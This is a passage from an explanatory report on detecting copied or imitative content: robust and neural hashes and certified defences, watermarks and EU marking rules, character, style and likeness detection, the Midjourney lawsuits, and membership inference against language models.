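With RD-PHash, far fewer bits are close to the threshold where a small change would flip them. Attacks flipped up to 71% fewer bits, and the hash kept a clear advantage even when the attacker knew the rotation it used. But the researchers counted flipped bits rather than lost matches, so it is unclear how many evasions RD-PHash would prevent. It also has no certificate of robustness, and it does not protect neural hashes.

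### DualShield and its certificate

DualShield, which Sun and colleagues published in August 2026, protects a neural hash without retraining it. When a file arrives, the software adds random noise to both the reference and the upload, compares them, repeats this many times and takes the majority result, a method called smoothing. DualShield also alters each reference image slightly before its owner publishes it, so that copies start further inside the matching region.

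The researchers attacked their eight neural hashes with and without these defences, using photographs and AI-generated pictures:

| Defence | White-box attacks that succeeded | Black-box attacks that succeeded | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 20.6% | Not comparable |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% | 0.252 |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% | 0.299 |

One of the eight is the CertPHash version that matches everything, which makes the averages look slightly too good. Without it, the white-box rate with both defences would be 13.5%.

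The certified radius is the size of change that provably cannot turn a match into a miss. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a cautious estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match. If an attacker changes the upload by an amount d, measured by the ℓ2 norm, that share cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The majority still favours a match while this is above one half, which holds for every d smaller than

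R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The researchers set σ to 0.10, so a p of 90% gives a radius R of 0.10 × 1.28, or 0.128. They estimated p from 5,000 noisy comparisons. Even when all 5,000 match, the cautious estimate of p is only 99.86%, which gives a radius of 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes averaged exactly that radius. The amount of noise and the number of comparisons therefore cap the measurable radius at about 0.3, and a hash might be sturdier than that.

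In terms of grey levels, the radius is tiny. The pictures were 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 786,432 values, and the researchers rescaled each value to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.3 evenly, each value moves by

0.3 / √786,432 × 255 ≈ 0.09 grey levels

An ordinary image file can't store a change of a tenth of a grey level. In whole levels, the guarantee covers changing about 5,800 values by one level each, which is less than 1% of the image's values. Saving the image as a JPEG usually changes it more than that.

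The attacks in the table were far larger. By the same conversion, the white-box attacks changed each value by about 11, 26 or 52 grey levels, depending on the budget, and succeeded 0.09%, 4.6% and 30.8% of the time against both defences together. Picture quality fell sharply as the budget grew, so many of the successful attacks would not meet the condition that a person sees little difference. These results are encouraging for DualShield in practice, but for any change above the certified radius, the only evidence is that the attacks tried so far have mostly failed.

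The certificate doesn't cover crops or rotations, which take an image far outside the certified radius, and DualShield can make a detector worse at handling them. After mild ordinary edits, SSCD missed 0.5% of copies without DualShield and 23.6% with it, mainly because of cropping and rotation. On a site where many people crop pictures and few optimise against the detector, DualShield could do more harm than good.

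Hardening also comes too late for pictures that are already online. If the illustrator posted her heron years ago, an attacker can start from the old file, so the results for smoothing alone probably better reflect how well she is protected. To harden new work, she would have to accept a change to the drawing itself, which is hard to see with some hashes but visibly alters the texture with DINOHash.

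A certified decision also takes a lot of computation, with 5,100 noisy comparisons for one pair of pictures, including 100 to find the likely answer. A platform with a million references would want to run this only on a shortlist. If it used an ordinary hash to draw up the shortlist, a copy that evaded that hash would never reach the stronger test.

### Watermarks as a second signal

A watermark is a hidden signal that someone puts into a file when making or publishing it. In most recent systems, one neural network adds a faint pattern that encodes a string of bits, and another network reads the bits back. To check for a particular 100-bit string, a verifier counts how many bits agree. An unmarked picture should agree on about 50, and Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that requiring at least 74 keeps the chance of a false match below one in a million.

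The rule for declaring a match matters as much for watermarks as for fingerprints. TrustMark, one of the watermarks in the benchmark, has a detector that looks for any valid message instead of an expected one. Depending on the version, this detector reported a watermark in at least one of four readings for 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked pictures. Comparing the same readings with an expected string produced no false matches.

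Singhi and colleagues argued in 2025 that watermarks fail in everyday use because compression and blurring destroy the fine detail that carries them. In the newer benchmark, however, the better watermarks survived compression, resizing and blur, although TrustMark failed after substantial crops. The benchmark tested watermarks only against ordinary processing, and the benchmark paper cites other researchers' proof that regenerating a picture removes invisible watermarks of this type.

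Only someone who controls a file before its release can put a watermark in it. An AI developer can mark everything its own service produces, but it has less control once people run the model on their own computers. Singhi and colleagues point out that if a watermarking model leaks, people can use it to fake marks.

Even a perfectly reliable mark from an AI developer would show only that a file was made by AI, not that it was derived from the illustrator's work. The picture of her heron on a bicycle and the picture of a tractor would carry the same mark, because both came from the same generator. The cropped repost of her drawing would carry none, although it is the clearest copy of the three. Watermarking her own drawings before posting them would help her trace reposts, but a generator could draw the heron afresh without reproducing her watermark.

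Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect it as artificial. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), gave older systems more time to comply. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the deadlines as 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that day on and 2 December 2026 for earlier ones. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* notes that the later deadline was the only extension the Omnibus granted under Article 50. Both dates have passed, so the duty now applies to old and new systems alike.

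The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it names no technique and sets no error rate. The European Commission has published a code of practice with practical steps, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes the code as voluntary. A provider can therefore choose among watermarks that differ widely in how well they survive editing.

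### Two detectors that fail together

Watermarks and fingerprints work so differently that each might catch copies the other misses. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this by watermarking their registered pictures and then applying the same 35 ordinary edits as before. Software recovered the TrustMark watermark from 62% of the altered copies, and DINOv2 identified 61%.

If watermark detection and DINOv2 failed independently, both would miss about 15% of copies (0.38 × 0.39). In fact both missed 31%, about twice as many, so together they found 69% rather than 85%. DINOv2 found only about one in five of the copies that had lost their watermark.

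The other pairings in the benchmark allow the same calculation:

| Watermark and fingerprint | Watermark alone | Fingerprint alone | Together, if independent | Together, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images: TrustMark and DINOv2 | 62% | 61% | 85% | 69% |
| Images: TrustMark and the 2021 challenge winner | 62% | 76% | 91% | 78% |
| Images: TrustMark and PDQ | 62% | 49% | 81% | 64% |
| Sound: AudioSeal and Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 75% | 71% |
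| Video: Video Seal and TMK+PDQF | 92% | 64% | 97% | 92% |

The video watermark had an easier test because the software only had to confirm an expected string, not identify which of many registered clips it had been given.

The two image detectors, TrustMark and DINOv2, often miss the same copies because some edits are hard for both. If two detectors each found every copy after an easy edit and none after a hard one, and 60% of the edits were easy, each would find 60% of the copies, and using both would still find only 60%. TrustMark and DINOv2 overlap less than that. The TrustMark watermark does better after added noise, added text or a change of perspective, and DINOv2 does better after padding or a slight rotation. But both miss the picture after a large crop, a strong rotation or a screenshot, or when someone pastes it onto another photograph. The two sound detectors' failures are closer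 to independent, since AudioSeal recovers some recordings that Chromaprint misses after telephone filtering or loud background music.

Adding a watermark can also interfere with fingerprint matching, because it alters the picture. When the library held the unmarked original, DINOv2 failed to match 6% of watermarked pictures, and the image version of ISCC, the international standard, failed to match 62%. Operators can avoid this by fingerprinting the watermarked file that they publish.

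The benchmark included no attacks aimed at a watermark and a fingerprint at the same time. The pair's 69% detection rate is an average over 35 equally weighted edits. Someone trying to get past both detectors would choose edits likely to defeat them, so the pair would probably find fewer than 69% of that person's copies.

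## Finding outputs that resemble a work without copying it

All of those edits and attacks started from a registered file. Someone who crops the heron drawing or pastes it onto a photograph has to keep it recognisable, so part of the original arrangement usually survives for a detector to find. An image generator builds a new picture from patterns it learned in training, and no region of its heron on a bicycle lines up with the illustrator's drawing. Even a perfect copy detector would miss that picture, although the user did nothing to evade detection.

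To find an output that resembles a work without copying it, software has to compare something more abstract than the file, such as a character, a voice, a tune or the wording of a joke. Somebody also has to decide how similar two of these must be to count as a match. The law protects some of them much better than others.

### Characters, styles, songs and jokes

A detector could look for the heron in new scenes by locating the figure in each picture, ignoring the background, and comparing the figure's embedding with those of several reference pictures. With several references, the software can learn to match the coat and beak and ignore the pose. US law protects characters within limits. In DC Comics v. Towle (2015), a case about replica Batmobiles, a federal appeals court held that a protected character must have physical as well as conceptual qualities, be recognisable whenever it appears,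 and be especially distinctive. Darth Vader would easily qualify, but a heron that has appeared in one drawing might not. The illustrator would still own the copyright in that drawing.

Style is harder to define, though software can compare colours, line weights and brush textures. Copyright doesn't protect a style as such. If a generator paints a harbour in the illustrator's washed-out blues and thin ink outlines, a good style detector should flag the picture, but the style alone wouldn't give her a copyright claim. A style match is more useful for choosing which pictures to check for copied details.

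A song combines a composition, a recording and a singer's voice. If someone uses AI to make a new version of a hit, the sounds are new, so an audio fingerprint has no original recording to recognise. Software can still recognise the tune by storing the steps between notes instead of the notes themselves. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins C C G G A A G, which in semitones is

0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2

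These steps stay the same if someone sings the song two semitones higher, the change that defeated three of the four audio systems in the October 2026 benchmark. Altering one note in the middle changes two of the six steps, so the altered melody would still match at a looser threshold, but so would other songs that happen to share a short run of steps.

US law treats a song's recording, its melody and lyrics, and the singer's voice separately. Section 114 of the US Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates the sound of an old one, but the songwriter keeps the rights in the melody and lyrics. Copyright doesn't cover the voice, so singers must rely on other law, such as the publicity rights that some US states recognise.

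A video can copy a joke's words while showing a different performer. Bot Mutiny's *Comedians Say Meta Allows AI Accounts Copying Jokes* (2026) summarises a WIRED report about the comedian Julia Jasunas, whose joke appeared on an Instagram account with 250,000 followers. The presenter, who appeared to be AI-generated, repeated it word for word, including the "ums" and "ahs". WIRED identified eight comics whose videos such accounts had replicated. Jasunas reported the video for impersonation. She said Meta replied that it broke no guideline because the presenter was passing the joke off as her own, not pretending to be Jasunas.

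Software could find that video by transcribing it and comparing the words. It might also compare gestures, since The A.V. Club's *Meta announces "Content Protection" for comedians robbed by AI* (2026) describes people using comedians' videos as performance capture and replacing only the performer. To find a reworded joke, software would need to compare meanings, and the comedian would have a weaker legal claim. Copyright covers a joke's wording but not its idea, and Meta's guidance for Instagram users lists short phrases among the things copyright generally doesn't cover. In Kaseberg v. Conaco, a dispute over jokes in Conan O'Brien's monologues, a judge decided in 2017 that the jokes had only thin protection, so another version would infringe only if it were virtually identical.

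### Searching the open web

Anyone can look for outputs that resemble a work with reverse image search, in which the user submits a picture instead of words. A crawler first collects images from public web pages. A neural network turns each image into an embedding, and the search engine builds an index that groups similar embeddings. When a user submits a picture, the engine computes its embedding, finds the closest groups and ranks the images in them by similarity. The user then decides which results matter.

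If an engine sorts a billion images into 100,000 equal groups and searches only the 20 closest to a query, it makes 200,000 comparisons instead of a billion. But *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains that an edit can move a picture's embedding into a different group. The engine may then never compare the copy with the original, even if a direct comparison would have matched them. One remedy is to alter an image slightly before publication so that its embedding sits near the middle of its group, where an edit is less likely to push it out. Like hardening in DualShield, this doesn't help with pictures that are already online.

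Meta's *How we protect intellectual property (IP) rights* describes Rights Manager, the company's counterpart to Content ID for videos on Facebook and Instagram, including live ones. Rights Manager checks other people's videos against a limited set of registered works, so the owner doesn't have to search. Reverse image search requires no registration and returns a ranked list instead of a yes or no, but the owner has to search for one picture at a time, and the search covers only what the crawler can reach.

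The ranked list helps when someone is looking for a resemblance. The illustrator could submit her drawing, scroll past the exact reposts and perhaps find the heron on a bicycle further down, with a similarity score too low for any automatic system to act on.

The success rate of this approach is uncertain. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) tested Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex with pictures from Wikimedia Commons. Each engine lists pages that contain the submitted picture and, separately, pictures that look like it. The first page listed was correct about 82% of the time for Google and 83% for Yandex. The engines have changed since then, and finding the same picture is much easier than finding a new picture of the same character.

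*Robustness of Reverse Image Search Engines in the Era of AI-generated Media* (Frick, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined how well newer versions of these engines handle edited and AI-generated images. It found several shortcomings and concluded that the engines must become more resilient to AI-generated content if investigators are to keep using them to trace pictures. Part of the difficulty is that a generated picture may have no original to find. An empty result could mean that the picture is new, that the crawler never reached the source, or that the index missed it.

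Better search can also hurt copyright owners in court. In the United States they generally have three years to sue, and under the discovery rule that period starts when they discover the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* reports that tools that can find decade-old images are testing this rule. If such a tool could have found the picture years ago, a defendant can argue that the owner should have looked. But the tools still miss some infringements. Late claims can also hurt innocent defendants, who after ten years may have lost the records that would prove they had permission.

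### Measuring style and character

Researchers have built measures for the kinds of resemblance that copy detectors ignore. Somepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, trained a network to give pictures in the same style similar embeddings, whatever the pictures showed. Copy detectors such as SSCD learn to ignore changes of colour, but colour is part of style, so the researchers altered their training pictures only in ways that preserve colour, such as flipping, rotating and resizing. A network like this should give a harbour scene and a portrait by the same painter similar embeddings, while a copy detector should give them very different ones.

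*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He et al., 2024) measured whether generators produced well-known characters. An AI model that can interpret images checked each output for the character. This is a sensible way to look for Mario, whom such a model can already recognise. It would not recognise the illustrator's heron, so someone would have to supply reference pictures, and the result would depend on how well the model generalised from them.

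*EditTrack* (2025) addresses the narrower question of whether someone made a suspicious picture by giving a particular original to an AI editing tool. It has each candidate tool repeat the edit, once on the original and once on the suspicious picture. If a tool made the suspicious picture, both results should look much like it, because a tool tends to give similar results for similar instructions and to change a picture little when it repeats an edit it has already made. Other tools introduce their own variations. If only one tool's results are both close to the suspicious picture, *EditTrack* attributes the picture to that original and that tool.

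This is stronger evidence of copying than a similarity score, because two artists can draw similar herons independently. But the investigator needs the right original and a list of tools that includes the one the person used. The method could help if someone uploaded the illustrator's drawing and asked for a bicycle, but not if they typed only a description, because then there was no original to edit.

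### Why a looser threshold is not enough

Suppose a detector scores how much each of six pictures resembles the illustrator's heron. The scores below are invented, and the legal positions in the last column are plausible but not certain.

| Picture | Score | Plausible legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting card that the illustrator licensed | 0.93 | Lawful |
| Parody with the heron on strike outside a post office | 0.86 | Lawful |
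| Heron on a bicycle, sold as a print | 0.84 | Infringing |
| Another artist's stork in a postman's cap | 0.71 | Lawful |
| Heron seen from behind, sold on a mug | 0.68 | Infringing |
| Photograph of a wild heron | 0.35 | Lawful |

At a threshold of 0.80, the detector catches the print but misses the mug, and also flags the card and the parody. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 catches the mug but also flags the stork. Raising it to 0.90 leaves only the card flagged, which the illustrator authorised.

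Better software could tell the stork from the heron by learning what distinguishes this heron from other birds in uniform. That would not help with the card or the parody, because both do show the heron, and the score does not reflect the card's licence or the parody's purpose.

### Likeness detection on YouTube

YouTube's likeness detection looks for a person instead of a work. People enrol by submitting a government ID and a short video of their face. According to YouTube, the system builds a template of the face from that video and images from the person's own uploads. It searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people and discards the data on everyone else. It doesn't scan older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*). In October 2025, YouTube began giving access to members of its programme for creators who earn money on the site. In May 2026, it opened the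 tool to all eligible creators aged 18 or over (PPC Land, *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*), though not in every country.

A face is a better target for detection than a style because it belongs to one person and a deepfake usually has to keep it recognisable. Someone who alters the face enough to evade the software may no longer fool viewers. In September 2026, YouTube began checking voices as well as faces to make matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026).

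On December 4, YouTube started rolling out a related tool for singers. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, explains that the tool looks for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's voice, and that the artist can ask for removal or leave the content up. Because the tool covers the voice but not the tune, if someone makes an AI version of one singer performing another writer's song, it can alert the singer but not the songwriter.

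YouTube told Axios that creators had flagged relatively few videos for removal in the first year of likeness detection (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice-president, described most of what the tool found as fairly benign or even good for the creators' business. The company gave no figures, and creators may leave a video up for reasons unrelated to whether it is lawful. Still, one would expect many harmless matches from a tool that looks for a face and can't judge why it is there. YouTube also warns enrolled creators that the tool may show them genuine footage of themselves, which its privacy rules do not allow them to remove.

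For most of that year, a match only put a video in a queue for the enrolled person to review. Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block the video. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can object. The uploader can argue that the person doesn't appear in the video, that the footage is authentic, that the person consented, or that the video is parody, satire or in the public interest. The first two grounds challenge the detection, while the last two accept the resemblance and defend the use. YouTube has to judge those defences without much help from the matching software.

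### Meta's Content Protection

Meta's Content Protection tool for creators began by detecting copies and is moving towards detecting resemblance. It first appeared on Facebook in 2025 and came to Instagram on November 17, 2026. Eligible creators enrol their future videos. The system looks for visual matches across both services, according to Instagram's description, quoted in Hutchinson's *Meta expands content protection to Instagram* (2026). When it finds a match, the creator can block it, add a label that links to the original, track its performance or let it stay up, according to Technopolis News' *Instagram extends its anti-repost tool to AI-altered videos* (2026).

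Visual matching would not normally find the copy of Jasunas's joke, because it shows a different person, but two other measures from Meta might. Technopolis News reports that Meta plans to detect AI-generated videos that keep a creator's original audio under new visuals, starting with a small group of creators. Meta is also testing what it calls script detection, which looks for copied scripts and jokes, although a spokesperson described this as a limited test separate from the main launch.

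Audio matching should work if the synthetic presenter is lip-syncing to the comedian's own recording. If an AI voice speaks the same words, only comparing scripts will help, and that comparison has to be looser if the thief also rewrites the joke. Comedians often tell jokes on the same premise without copying one another, so a looser comparison would produce matches that are harder to judge. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has acknowledged that Meta won't get everything right at first.

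### Blocking characters at generation

Before generating a picture, an AI developer can refuse requests that name a character or rewrite them to remove the name. During generation, it can apply a negative prompt, an instruction about what to leave out. Afterward, it can check the picture before showing it to the user.

Blocking characters' names doesn't stop image generators from drawing them. In a study by He and colleagues, the words "videogame, plumber" consistently led generators to draw Mario, even though the prompt didn't name him. A filter that blocked those words would also block requests for other plumbers. The researchers also found that rewriting prompts, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E, wasn't enough by itself, and they recommended adding measures such as negative prompts.

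A check on the finished picture doesn't depend on the user's wording, but it again raises the problem of where to set the threshold. It also needs a list of characters to look for. A developer can easily list a large studio's characters, but it probably hasn't heard of the illustrator's heron.

### The dispute over Midjourney's outputs

Hollywood studios want a court to make Midjourney use protections of this kind. Disney and Universal sued the company in June 2025, and the court has since combined their case with a similar one from Warner Bros. According to *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios argue that Midjourney copied their characters to train its models, and that it infringes again by supplying subscribers with pictures and videos of them. The order for Midjourney to hand over its training data mainly concerns the argument about training.

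The second argument is about outputs. The law firm Ashurst reproduces examples from the complaint that show WALL-E, a Stormtrooper, Shrek, and Hiccup and Toothless from *How to Train Your Dragon*. According to Naraghi's *Major Studios Strike Back*, the studios want an injunction to stop Midjourney's image and video services until copyright protections are in place. They point out that the company already filters adult content and gore, so it could use similar technology for their characters. Yelena Ambartsumian, a lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, thinks Midjourney doesn't want such controls because its users like recognisable characters.

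Midjourney's overall defence is fair use. In its answer to the complaint, quoted in WDWNT's *Disney and Universal ‘Can’t Have it Both Ways’*, the company argues that it cannot know whether an image infringes unless the copyright owner notifies it and it learns how someone is using the image. It gives non-commercial fan art, experimentation and social criticism as legitimate reasons to make pictures of popular characters. It also says its system creates new images and does not store or retrieve copyrighted works.

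Midjourney is right that software cannot tell lawful fan art from an infringing print by looking at the picture, but a filter can still block every picture of Darth Vader. Midjourney and the studios disagree about who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. Blocking the character would deprive users of some lawful pictures, while waiting for notices leaves the studios to find infringing pictures one at a time, after people have already made them.

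It also matters how easily the generator produces these characters, but the evidence is incomplete. In June 2026 a judge refused to make Disney disclose the prompts it had tried that did not generate material in the complaint, so outsiders can't tell how many attempts the studios needed to get a typical Shrek. The same ruling denied Midjourney's request for details of how the studios use AI. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to review that decision. Midjourney argues that if the studios also train models on other people's copyrighted work, this would be evidence that their industry considers the practice fair.

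In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the studios' claim of contributory infringement, which would make it liable for its users' infringement. Midjourney argues that a service is not liable merely because some people use it to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court decision that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. PayAuthors reports that the motion was still pending in October. The motion doesn't cover the claim that Midjourney itself infringes by distributing the pictures.

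Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that in May a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the same studios' claims in a similar case against the companies behind Hailuo AI, a Chinese service. The judge found it plausible that generating near-perfect likenesses of the studios' characters was both direct infringement and secondary infringement, which means responsibility for infringement by users. The ruling allows the case to continue but doesn't decide it, and near-perfect likenesses are the easiest outputs to recognise. A court that ordered Midjourney to block characters would also have to consider looser resemblances, such as a green ogre that only partly resembles Shrek.

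## Membership inference and whether a model was trained on a work

In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing in which both sides set out their positions, the studios suing Midjourney say there is "no question" that it trained on their works, because its service produces countless pictures and videos of them. The inference is strong for famous characters, since a model that draws Shrek on request must have learned about him from somewhere, although it could also have learned what he looks like from fan art and toy advertisements.

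For most works, there is no such evidence. A language model trained on every page of a little-read novel might never write anything that the author would recognise. Membership inference looks for weaker evidence in the probabilities that the model assigns to the novel's words.

### The signal

Membership inference began as a way to test whether models leak private information about their training data, which is why researchers call the tests "attacks". Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, asked whether someone who could only query a model could tell if a given record was in its training data. They trained a second model to recognise differences between the first model's predictions on records it had been trained on and its predictions on other records. The models they tested included some built with Google's and Amazon's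 commercial services, and one of their datasets came from hospital discharge records, where the mere fact that someone is included is sensitive.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. The *loss* of a text x with n tokens measures how badly the model predicted it:

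loss(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

If a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the average loss per token is 1.07. If training on the phrase raises them to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.78. The simplest membership test therefore classifies a text as training data if its loss is below a threshold.

The trouble is that a software licence has a low loss under almost any model, because it reads like thousands of other licences, while a poem full of invented words has a high loss even after training. Some tests try to correct for this by dividing the loss by the text's compressed size, or by looking only at the tokens the model found least likely. A more direct correction uses a second model as a reference:

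reference ratio(x) = loss under the reference model − loss under the tested model

Suppose the licence has a loss of 0.90 under both models, and the poem has a loss of 4.10 under the reference and 4.05 under the tested model. By the loss test, the licence is more likely to have been in the training data, but the reference ratio is 0 for the licence and 0.05 for the poem, which points to the poem. This difference in losses is called a ratio because subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing probabilities. The ideal reference would be the same model trained on the same data without the text in question, but almost nobody has such a model.

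### Why a high score is not proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no such test can give a judge reliable evidence about a commercial model. Their argument has four premises:

1. A score is convincing only if it would be unlikely for a model that had not trained on the work. The owner therefore has to show that the test's false-positive rate is low.
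2. That rate is a probability over all the models that the developer might have trained without the work, while the work itself stays the same.
3. Nobody outside the company can train such models to measure the rate, because the data and procedure are secret and each training run is very expensive.
4. The substitutes that researchers use instead measure something else.

If all four hold, the false-positive rate is unknown, and the developer can plausibly deny everything.

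A copyright owner needs to know how often a detector would wrongly flag their particular text across possible models that weren't trained on it. Testing the detector on a thousand texts that were certainly not in one model's training data instead measures how often it wrongly flags different texts for that model. Zhang and colleagues imagine an unusual text that, by chance, gets a low loss from half of all models that never trained on it. A test on ordinary texts could show no false positives even though the false positive rate for the unusual text is 50%.

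Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. The usual substitute for comparison is text published after the developer finished collecting data. But newer articles mention newer events, so a test can separate the two groups by date and seem to detect training. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this problem, but the test then covers only works published in those few weeks. The developer may also have last collected the website that published them a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the suspected texts was in the training data.

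An author could instead compare the published book with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in the text than "Leo Osborne", because the web has many pages about Harry Potter. For the same reason, they are unconvinced by authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's summaries of their books, since a model could learn a plot from an encyclopedia entry.

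The third premise is the most open to exceptions, because some developers publish their data and code. But anyone with enough access to retrain a model can usually search the training data for the work, which makes the test unnecessary.

### Markers planted in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence that doesn't depend on the unknown rate. One kind is a marker, or canary, that the owner plants before publication. A news site might draw one meaningless string at random from a list of 1,000 and hide it in an article's HTML code, where crawlers collect it but readers don't see it. Later, the site measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks them. If the model never trained on the published string, that string is no more likely than any other to come near the top. A test that accepts the top k of N strings therefore has a false-positive rate of at most

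k / N

With 1,000 strings and k = 10, the false positive rate is 1%. No retraining is needed, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw, not the developer's training run. The draw must be truly random, and the string must be so meaningless that nobody quotes it elsewhere. In court, the owner would presumably also have to prove that the draw preceded publication and that the other 999 strings stayed private.

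Another option is to watermark the text itself. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner uses software that writes with slightly more green words than usual. A model trained on that text also tends to use more green words. According to Zhang and colleagues, a statistical test can detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. No single author supplies 5% of a large model's training data, so the method suits an owner who suspects a company of fine-tuning a model on a particular collection. Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as evidence of training, where the model reproduces a passage too long to be a coincidence.

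Markers don't help with works that are already online. A marker can also prove only that the developer used a copy containing it, so a hidden string on a publisher's website would not reveal training on a pirated scan of the book. A developer that strips invisible text from web pages would remove many markers without looking for them.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues at KTH in Stockholm used OLMo 2 1B, a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data and the exact order of that data in training. They started from a saved copy of the model and repeated its final pretraining stage of 50 billion tokens in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of the chunks of text with their own documents. The institute's original run had none of these documents, so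 it served as a near-identical control.

The documents came in 7,814 pairs, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and had similar lengths and similar losses before the experiment. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the selected document appeared once and was new to the model. To check that it was new, the researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more.

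Training on a document a single time left a trace. On average, the reference ratio rose by 0.0221 more for the included document than for its partner, equivalent to making each token about 2% more probable. The included document's ratio rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs, far more than chance would produce.

But the gain varied a lot across document pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, larger than the average gain itself. With all the documents ranked together, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767. A threshold that flagged 1% of the excluded documents caught only 3.8% of the included ones. Among scores that don't use a reference model, the loss had an AUC of 0.519 against the matched partners, and the best score reached 0.566.

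Adjusting each score for the estimated noise in that document raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of source raised it to 16.5%, and doing both raised it to 31.4%. With separate thresholds alone, the test caught 52% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The test can therefore identify some single documents. But these refinements were not part of the original plan, and they need comparison texts from the same source as well as a reference model that a real claimant would rarely have.

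### What a positive result is worth

How much to trust a positive result depends on how many of the tested texts were in the training data to begin with. If π is that share, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of positives that are correct is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For the plain reference ratio, t is 3.8% and f is 1%:

| Share of tested texts that were in the training data | Share of positives that are correct |
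|---|---|
| 50% | 79% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 3.7% |
| 0.2% | 0.8% |

If 100 of 10,000 texts were in the training data, the test would find about four of them and wrongly flag 99 others. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8, whatever they were before. This is useful support for a claimant who already has good reason to be suspicious, such as a leaked list of sources, but the test is a poor way to search a large catalogue for works that may have been used in training.

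### Testing a collection

A publisher with many works can ask whether the developer trained on the collection, and this is much easier to answer. Document-to-document variation averages out as the collection grows. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average gain was 0.71 standard deviations, so for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting real training, the number of matched pairs needed is roughly

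((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

or 13 pairs after rounding up. Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Banaei and colleagues checked the answer by drawing sets of 13 pairs from their results, and the test detected training in 81% of the draws. A false-positive rate of 5% is high for an accusation in court. By the same formula, a rate of one in a thousand would take about 31 pairs, still a small number for a newspaper.

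The quality of the reference matters more. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was another of the institute's own runs, which used the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the saved model from before the final stage. An outsider can't easily obtain even the reference that needed 14, because it requires the developer's exact mixture of training data.

The matched partners are just as hard to replace, because training also affected documents that the model never saw. ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text, and the reference ratio of *excluded* arXiv papers rose by 0.0421, almost twice the 0.0232 that inclusion itself added for such papers. The model had become better at predicting scientific papers. When the researchers compared 13 papers that were in neither run with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the collection as a member in more than 99.9%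 of trials. Adding more papers would only strengthen the wrong result, because all of them have the same advantage over the posts.

A publisher would therefore need similar articles that it was certain the developer had never obtained. It could prepare by writing articles in similar pairs and flipping a coin to decide which one in each pair to publish, much as the researchers did. But other websites might still quote the published articles, which is the same problem as with Harry Potter.

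### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Popular works appear in training data many times, and this helps the test considerably. The researchers inserted some arXiv papers more than once:

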